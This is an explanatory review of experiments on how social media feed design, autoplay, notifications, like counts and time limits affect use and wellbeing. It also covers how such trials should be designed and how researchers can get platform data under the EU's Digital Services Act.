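The main result is that the five new rankings, pooled together, raised time on X by 0.32 minutes a day, or about a tenth. But this figure is identical to the one for the first two rankings alone, and the same is true for Facebook and Reddit, so the other three rankings seem to have contributed almost nothing to the pooled result. A simple average of all five gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes. The individual results still support the researchers' broader point that a platform's own ranking does not always maximise the time people spend on it.

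None of the rankings had a significant effect on wellbeing. The pooled estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about −0.04 to +0.03. That range excludes the gain of 0.06 that people got from leaving Facebook in 2020, although the two trials used different questionnaires. The extension worked only on computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so a ranking that covered all their use might have a larger effect.

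The experience index fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall. It is based on whether people report having recently made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful there, been affected negatively or seen something "bad for the world". Someone who reads more news could report more bad things without thinking the feed had got worse. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may simply be depressing, and notes that the rankings had not been refined through user testing. The two rankings with the clearest falls also inserted posts from accounts that people did not follow.

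The political benefit was small too. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes another experiment with a bridging ranking, which in some cases increased agreement between liberals and conservatives. A different ranking made participants' factual judgements more accurate. Both are reasonable goals for a feed, but they don't measure users' wellbeing.

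### Changing the controls

Autoplay removes a stopping point, so turning it off should shorten viewing sessions. Schaffner and colleagues tested this on 76 American Netflix users in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025). Without autoplay, people watched less per day and in shorter sessions. The study did not measure wellbeing. Its result may not carry over to short videos, where people can swipe to the next one even without autoplay.

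In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. People who got none saw few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing out, which fits the idea that people check their phones partly for relief. The trial covered notifications from every app, so it can't show how much social media contributed.

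Instagram began hiding like counts from some users in 2019, partly to reduce social pressure. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that the company's tests had found no change in overall wellbeing. That year Instagram let users choose whether to hide the counts. Hiding them removes an easy way for users to compare themselves with others, but users can still see who has responded to them, so much of the social reward remains.

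Another approach is to make an app slower to open. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, studied 280 people who had installed an app that pauses briefly when they try to open certain other apps and asks whether they want to continue. They backed out 36% of the time. By the sixth week they were also trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first. If both figures held in the sixth week, openings would have fallen to about 0.64 × 0.63 = 40% of first-week attempts. There was no control group, though, and people who install such an app already want to cut down. In a separate online experiment, the option to back out mattered more than the delay.

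Time limits work better when they are hard to override. The optional limits in the *Digital Addiction* trial, which most people could not lift until the next day, cut use by 16%. TikTok's one-hour prompt for teenagers can be dismissed by entering a passcode. The prompt reduced average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal figures that became public in a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024.

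### The sleep reminders that kept people up

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds in which they told viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. The platform then gave these clips a boost for a random 10% of its users from 29 April to 6 May. Between 1 and 5 a.m., their ranking scores became

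score = usual score + b

where b is a small constant that the platform has not disclosed. The boost stopped once one of the clips had appeared in a person's feed. Since the average user is shown about 400 videos a day, it changed at most one video in about 3,200 over the eight days.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users assigned the boost with 100,000 who were not. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of users assigned the boost and 2.3% of the others.

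| Outcome | During the campaign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
| Total use | +2.18% | About +1% for six weeks, then no detectable difference |
| Watching live streams | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The average user spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, so a 2.18% rise is about 2.4 minutes. Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the rise. There was no difference among people who never opened the app at night, since the boost could not reach them.

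The boost caused only about one person in six to see a reminder, so the effect on each of them must have been much larger than the average. Luo and colleagues estimate that seeing a reminder raised late-night use by 93%. That percentage is probably too high, because it is relative to the average for all users, about a third of whom never used the app at night, and those who saw a reminder presumably started from a higher level.

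According to Luo and colleagues, the campaign gave the recommender evidence of a taste it had underestimated, a process they call "forced exploration". Suppose the system estimates that Ana would finish 20% of celebrity videos, when she would really finish 60%. It rarely shows her any, so it gets little evidence to correct the estimate. If it changes its recommendations only when the evidence passes some threshold, the error can persist. The boost puts a celebrity video in her feed, she watches to the end, and the estimate rises enough that the system keeps showing her more after the boost ends.

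The main evidence is that types of video celebrity fans already tended to see, such as games and anime, gained a larger share of people's recommendations, and this lasted for weeks after the campaign. The novelty of the clips alone would not easily explain this. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the system would have had some evidence of their interest but not enough. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

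Other details fit the explanation less well. Celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommendations, while the proportional increase for games was more than twice as large. It is also surprising that the system could learn so much from a single clip about someone who sees hundreds of videos a day.

After seeing the clips, people became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, with no significant link to how closely the category was related to celebrities. This makes it less likely that the clips worked as advertisements for celebrities, which should have made people more willing to watch celebrity-related videos in particular. Luo and colleagues take the result as a sign that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They can't rule out that the clips made people more attached to the platform in general, but live-stream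 viewing didn't change, which is evidence against that explanation.

Habit is another possibility. People who stay up late for a week may find it easier to do so the next week, and the effect on night use faded gradually, much as the effect of the payments did in the *Digital Addiction* trial. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would have led people to repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas what they saw changed. But people may watch different things at 3 a.m. than at lunchtime. If so, staying up later could have shifted their feeds towards games and anime, making the change in content a result of the extra use as well as a cause. The experiment randomised the reminders but not the system's response to them, so its evidence that the campaign backfired is stronger than its evidence for why.

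Interference between the groups probably made the measured effect smaller than the true effect. The system learns from all its users together, so what it learned from the boosted group may also have changed the control group's feeds.

Luo and colleagues had no data on sleep, mood or satisfaction, and they say the effect on users' welfare remains an open question. If the system did identify what people like, users may have enjoyed their extra minutes more than what they would otherwise have done. But much of the increase came in the middle of the night, when the alternative was often sleep.

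### Less use or better mood?

There is little evidence on how the changes that most clearly cut use affect wellbeing. Studies of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram did not report wellbeing, and neither did studies of turning off autoplay. Mood improved when notifications came in batches. It worsened when people saw more hostile posts, although this made no clear difference to how often they liked or reposted things. Hiding like counts on Instagram and switching off the algorithm on X had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

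A redesign can also reduce both use and wellbeing. Hiding toxic posts reduced use in one trial and worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression in another. Two of the prosocial rankings cut time on Facebook but made people's reported experiences slightly worse. Companies and regulators therefore can't treat a fall in screen time as proof that a redesign has helped.

### Laws that require an unpersonalised feed

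The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests). Since 2022, China has required companies to let people switch off personalised recommendations. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Australia has proposed an opt-out, "my feed, my way", that would let people go back to seeing posts from friends, family and pages they follow.

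Perhaps few people would switch off personalised recommendations if given the option. Ammon News' *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would. That is close to the 24% of participants in the X experiment who were already using the chronological feed. If a fifth of Facebook's users switched to a non-personalised feed and each then spent a fifth less time there, total use would fall by about 4%.

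The average effect of a forced switch may also be a poor predictor of the effect of an optional one, because the people who choose to switch could be those with the most to gain. The X experiment provides some evidence on this, because it moved half of the people who had chosen the chronological feed back to the algorithmic one. They used X more than those who stayed, but their life satisfaction did not detectably change. This estimate is less precise than the one for people who moved the other way, so keeping the chronological feed could still have a modest benefit.

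The trials also show that an unpersonalised feed is not neutral. On Facebook and Instagram, it contained more untrustworthy material than the personalised feed. On X, it still included accounts that people had found through the algorithm. On an app like TikTok, where most videos come from strangers, an unpersonalised feed has to select videos by another rule, such as local popularity, and the trials of chronological feeds provide little evidence about feeds of that kind.

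Moehring and colleagues argue that today's default feeds and chronological ones are not the only options. They want platforms to offer several recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value to the user, and to make that kind the default for minors. If a platform knew too little about what benefits a child in the long term, it would fall back on an unpersonalised feed. This would be more ambitious than an off switch, but platforms would have to be able to measure long-term value, and no trial of ranking has yet shown how to increase it.

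There are good reasons to let people opt out of personalised feeds, even if opting out doesn't improve their wellbeing. They may not want a company to profile them, or may prefer to decide for themselves what they see. But the trials of chronological feeds give lawmakers little reason to promise that people who opt out will feel better.

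## What evidence would show that a design change improves wellbeing?

Showing that a redesigned feed makes people better off requires separate evidence for each of five claims: the change altered what people saw or had to do, this altered how they used the platform, they felt better as a result, the improvement lasted, and it persisted after the ranking software retrained on their new behaviour.

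| Claim | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The change altered exposure | Logs of what appeared on people's screens | People turn the old setting back on |
| Exposure altered behaviour | Logs of use across all of a person's apps | People move to another app |
| Behaviour altered wellbeing | Questionnaires, compared between randomly assigned groups | The time people gave up was worth having |
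| The gain lasted | The same questionnaires months later | The novelty wears off |
| The gain survived retraining | A group whose ranking model learns from people using the new design | Retraining raises engagement in some other way |

Retraining is easy to overlook because a short trial usually ends before retraining affects the results. In the sleep-reminder experiment, Luo and colleagues found that use stayed higher for weeks, apparently because the system had learned from people's responses to the reminders.

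Random assignment can show that the change caused each outcome, but not that one outcome caused another. If people without autoplay watch less and feel better, they may feel better because watching less lets them sleep more, or simply because they like being in control of the app. To tell these apart, researchers could run a second experiment in which they pay people to watch less but leave autoplay on. A regulator could decide whether to require the change without knowing why it worked, as long as its effect on wellbeing was clear.

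### Why not use screen time?

Less screen time does not necessarily mean better wellbeing, though companies may be tempted to use it as a measure because they already record it. A 20-minute drop may help someone sleep if it comes from scrolling after midnight, but may make them lonelier if it comes from talking to friends.

Average ratings of individual videos can rise even if a design change doesn't improve wellbeing. Suppose that with autoplay, Ana watches ten videos she would give five stars and ten she would give three, so her average is four. Without autoplay, she watches only the five-star videos, and her average rises to five. The average rose because she skipped the three-star videos, and whether her evening improved depends on what she did instead.

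Brain scans are an even worse substitute for measuring wellbeing, because inferring a state of mind from an active brain region is unreliable. A weaker brain response to likes could mean that a person craves them less or enjoys them less.

### Choosing an outcome

Researchers should name one primary outcome before the trial starts. If they test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the change does nothing, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant effect. Preregistering the outcome lets others check that the researchers didn't pick it after seeing the results.

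A trial should measure wellbeing with a validated scale, one that researchers have checked for consistency and against related measures. On the World Health Organization's five-question index, for example, people report how often in the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. This index would suit a change that might help people sleep. With life satisfaction questions, people judge their life as a whole. Their answers tend to change more slowly, so these questions suit a longer trial.

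People's memory of the past two weeks also depends on their mood when they fill in the form. Researchers can reduce this problem by texting participants several times a day to ask about their current mood. The texts should arrive at random times, because a survey that appears only inside the app doesn't record how people feel after they stop using it.

Asking participants about their mood repeatedly also makes a trial more precise. Suppose half of the variation in single mood reports comes from lasting differences between people and half from temporary changes in mood. Averaging 20 reports per person removes nearly all the temporary variation, so the trial needs about half as many participants to detect the same improvement.

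### How many people does a trial need?

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that if the true effect is d, eight in ten such trials would find a significant result.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
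|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.016 | 61,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The last row may be closest to what a modest redesign would achieve. Leaving Facebook in the 2020 trials freed 37 minutes a day and improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. If the benefit were proportional to the time, a redesign that cut use by 10 minutes a day would improve it by about 0.016. The effect could be larger if the redesign removed the minutes people valued least. Otherwise, few researchers could afford a study large enough to detect it without a platform's help.

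Adjusting for participants' wellbeing at the start can reduce the number of people a trial needs. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the trial needs only 51% as many, or about 3,200 per group to detect an effect of 0.05. Poor compliance increases the number needed. If half of the participants turn the old setting back on, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people.

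Researchers should also decide in advance on the smallest effect worth having, because they need it to interpret a null result. Suppose they choose 0.05 standard deviations. If a trial with 1,570 people per group estimates an effect of exactly zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.07, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. With 6,280 people per group, the interval narrows to about −0.035 to 0.035, which rules out a worthwhile benefit. The choice of threshold is partly a value judgement. A small average gain might justify a new default that anyone can change, but not a rule that takes away something many people enjoy.

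An average can also hide effects on people at greater risk. Moehring and colleagues recommend oversampling minors and the heaviest users, such as the top 1% or 0.1%. However, a trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference between two equal-sized subgroups as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

### Drop-outs, expectations and other apps

A large trial can still be wrong if the people who drop out of one group differ from those who drop out of the other. If wellbeing scores follow a bell curve and the unhappiest 3% of one group leave, that group's average rises by about 0.07 standard deviations, more than the estimated benefit of leaving Facebook, even though nobody feels better. Researchers should keep surveying people who reject the new design, analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, and report how the result would change if the missing people had done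 badly.

Participants who notice a change may expect to feel better, as in trials of quitting social media. This is easier to deal with in a trial of a redesign, because the control group can also receive a visible change, such as new playback buttons. Researchers can tell everyone that the study tests playback settings, then ask at the end what they thought it was about. If only those who guessed the purpose report feeling better, their expectations are a likely explanation.

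If a design change reduces time on a platform, that platform's logs can't show what people did instead. With participants' permission, researchers can record use of other apps and ask about sleep, exercise and time with friends. The trial is still valid if participants move to another app, since people would probably do the same after a real launch. But the effect could be different if every platform had to make the change, because people would have fewer alternatives.

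### When one group affects the other

Suppose hiding a teenager's like counts improves her wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations, and hiding her friends' counts adds up to 0.06 more, in proportion to the share of friends affected. If researchers hide the counts for a random half of users, about half of each user's friends are affected, so both groups gain about 0.03 from this. Comparing the groups therefore shows a gain of only 0.02, although hiding the counts for everyone would produce a gain of 0.08.

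Creators cause interference as well. If a redesign affects only 1% of viewers, few creators will change their videos to suit it, but more might after a full launch. For example, if the redesign removes autoplay, they might end each video on a cliffhanger.

The groups can also affect each other through a shared ranking model. When a company tests two algorithms and trains both on everyone's data, each partly reflects what the other showed people. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Often one algorithm benefits more than the other from the shared data.

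In a study of a recommender used by millions of people, Brennan and colleagues found signs that data from some countries had changed what people in other countries saw. The company had boosted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with that content was higher where people's tastes had already overlapped more with those in the boosted countries.

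The table gives three remedies that Brennan and colleagues compared using theory and simulation.

| Design | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster assignment | Puts whole groups of similar users in the same condition | Clusters are never perfectly separate |
| Separate training data | Trains each algorithm only on its own group's data | Less data makes recommendations worse |
| Separate users and items | Also gives each group its own share of the content | Leaves less to recommend as well as less data |

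Training each group's algorithm on separate data can introduce a new bias if the groups differ in size, because the smaller group's algorithm has less data to learn from. A company can avoid this by creating two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the comparison. Keeping the data completely separate is often infeasible, according to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025).

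Cluster assignment also helps keep friends in the same group, since researchers can assign whole schools. It requires a larger sample, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. With 200 pupils per school, and 2% of the variation in wellbeing lying between schools, the trial needs 1 + (199 × 0.02) ≈ 5 times as many pupils as one that assigns them individually. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would then take about 7,800 pupils, or 39 schools, in each group.

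### Holding a group back for a year

Platforms run thousands of experiments a year, many lasting only days or weeks. Moehring and colleagues propose that every platform also start a holdout experiment each year and run it for at least 12 months. The holdout group would keep the design in place at the start, while everyone else received the year's changes. The only new changes the holdout group would receive are those meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, without raising engagement or revenue.

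Platforms would have to compare how many people in each group were still active after 1, 6 and 12 months, survey people about good and bad experiences, and measure broader outcomes such as wellbeing. They would publish the combined results, which an independent auditor would check each year, but would not have to reveal the individual changes. Moehring and colleagues expect this to change companies' incentives, because the public could see when a year of changes had raised engagement but left people dissatisfied.

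There are precedents for long-running tests that withhold a feature from some users. Facebook has kept a group of users without ads for years, and Twitter similarly kept a group without a personalised feed. Both companies have shared results.

The proposal would be a good test of a company's overall direction but would reveal little about any one design. If a platform added autoplay, a new ranking model and fewer notifications in the same year, the comparison would measure only their combined effect. It also could not detect harm from features that existed when the year began, since both groups would start with them. Platforms would also define some of the measures themselves, so they might choose ones that made their changes look good.

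A common objection to long-running tests is their cost. A change whose benefits appear after a year may look like a failure in the first few weeks, which makes it hard for a company to persist. Keeping an old version of an app running for a holdout group is also expensive, and doing it badly would bias the results. If engineers stopped retraining the holdout group's models, its feed would get worse and the new design would look better by comparison. The risk of such bias is one reason Moehring and colleagues want an auditor.

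A low survey response rate is a problem mainly because the few people who answer may differ from everyone else. A large platform can still collect enough answers. If only 1% of people respond, getting 6,280 answers per group means inviting about 630,000 people per group, which is 0.6% of users on a platform with 100 million.

Privacy is another objection. Most users never learn that they are in a holdout group, and linking their mood to their viewing history creates a very sensitive record. Publishing only averages keeps that record from the public, but the company still holds it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that a formal assessment of privacy risks is likely to be mandatory once a platform has identified systemic risks. They also say platforms should stop collecting data to profile someone who is using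 an unprofiled feed. A platform testing such a feed would therefore need a separate justification for any data it collected, and it should ask users for consent to the wellbeing surveys.

### Can outside researchers get the data?

In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to introduce default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

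The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms, those that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. Researchers can ask a platform for public data, such as posts and comments, or apply to a national regulator for internal data. A company that breaches the Act can face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

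Public data can't show what a particular person saw, and it is also an incomplete record of posts. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe an audit that used test accounts on Instagram and TikTok. Meta's research tool left out nearly half of the Instagram posts shown to the accounts, because the people who posted them had too few followers. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok's website sends to a browser. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct this failure.

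Internal data would be much more useful for studying wellbeing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists what researchers may request, including A/B test results, the data used to personalise recommendations, and records of what individuals saw and how they responded. A company's commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing a request, though they may justify stricter security. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large platforms.

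This route opened on 29 October 2025. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS said in a keynote that the regulators had approved none by mid-September (summarised in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

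Even researchers whose application is approved may not be able to answer the question. The regulation acknowledges that a platform can't hand over data that does not exist, so if a company has never measured its users' wellbeing, researchers will find only engagement figures. The Act also gives them access only to data, so they can't use it to run an experiment. They could recruit their own participants, measure wellbeing themselves and ask for those people's exposure records, but they would still need the company, or a tool such as a browser extension, to change the design.

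### A trial of switching autoplay off

Autoplay is a good candidate for a trial because regulators are acting on it. The European Commission named it as an addictive feature in its July 2026 findings on Instagram and Facebook, alongside infinite scroll, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). The existing Netflix experiment did not measure wellbeing, and a trial with two groups of the same size, about 38 people each, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.64 standard deviations or more.

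Suppose a large video app with autoplay agrees to a 12-month trial with three groups of a million adults each.

| Group | Autoplay | Whose behaviour trains the ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Control | On | The control group's |
| Off | Off | The control group's |
| Off and retrained | Off | Its own |

Comparing "off" with the control group shows the effect of turning off autoplay alone. Comparing "off and retrained" with "off" shows the effect of retraining, and comparing it with the control group best approximates the effect of a full launch. The groups are this large because a ranking model needs a lot of data. The two models train on equal numbers of people so that neither benefits from a larger sample.

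Retraining the model could matter because autoplay affects what it learns. With autoplay on, a video may play to the end because the viewer has left the room or fallen asleep. With autoplay off, people choose each video, so the model might get better at finding videos they want, or equally at finding videos they can't resist starting.

Before assigning anyone, the researchers recruit 7,850 survey participants for each group, which leaves 6,280 per group if a fifth drop out. The primary outcome is the score on the World Health Organization's index after 12 months. The smallest worthwhile effect is 0.05 standard deviations, or one point out of 100 if scores have a standard deviation of 20. The researchers preregister the outcome and the smallest worthwhile effect, along with one subgroup of people who often watch after midnight, whom they oversample.

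Participants also fill in the index at the start and after 12 weeks. At both points, they answer mood questions at random times for a week. Some let the researchers log their use of other apps. All three groups get new playback buttons. Anyone can turn autoplay on or off, but they stay in their original group for the analysis.

Researchers should first check the logs to confirm that far fewer videos start automatically in the two groups without autoplay. Otherwise, the trial has tested very little. The table gives some possible results after 12 months, each as a difference from the control group in standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.035.

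| Off | Off and retrained | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.10 | Confirms a worthwhile benefit that survives retraining |
| +0.05 | +0.05 | Shows a benefit, but perhaps one too small to matter |
| +0.10 | +0.01 | Retraining removes most of the benefit, so a launch would probably not help |
| 0 | 0 | Refutes a worthwhile average benefit |
| −0.06 | −0.06 | Shows that the change does harm |

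These interpretations would be the same whether viewing time fell by 2% or 20%. If it fell by 20% and wellbeing did not change, the reason might be found in the other logs, such as people spending the time on another app. This result would still be evidence against a benefit from changing one app, but not against a benefit from a rule that covered all apps.

A positive result would be weaker if the gain appeared at 12 weeks but disappeared by 12 months, or occurred only among people who guessed the purpose of the trial. Unequal drop-out between the groups would also weaken it, especially if the people who left had started out unhappier. A gain without any change in viewing would be harder to interpret, because people might feel better from choosing each video or might just be pleased that the company had removed something they disliked.

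If the average effect were zero but people who watch after midnight gained 0.15, the researchers would have good reason to run a second trial in that group. Meanwhile, a company could turn autoplay off at night and let people turn it back on. The main gap in the design is how creators would respond, because three million viewers might be too few to make them change their videos. To measure that response, the company would have to turn autoplay off across a whole country or language, so that the change affected most of a creator's audience at once.
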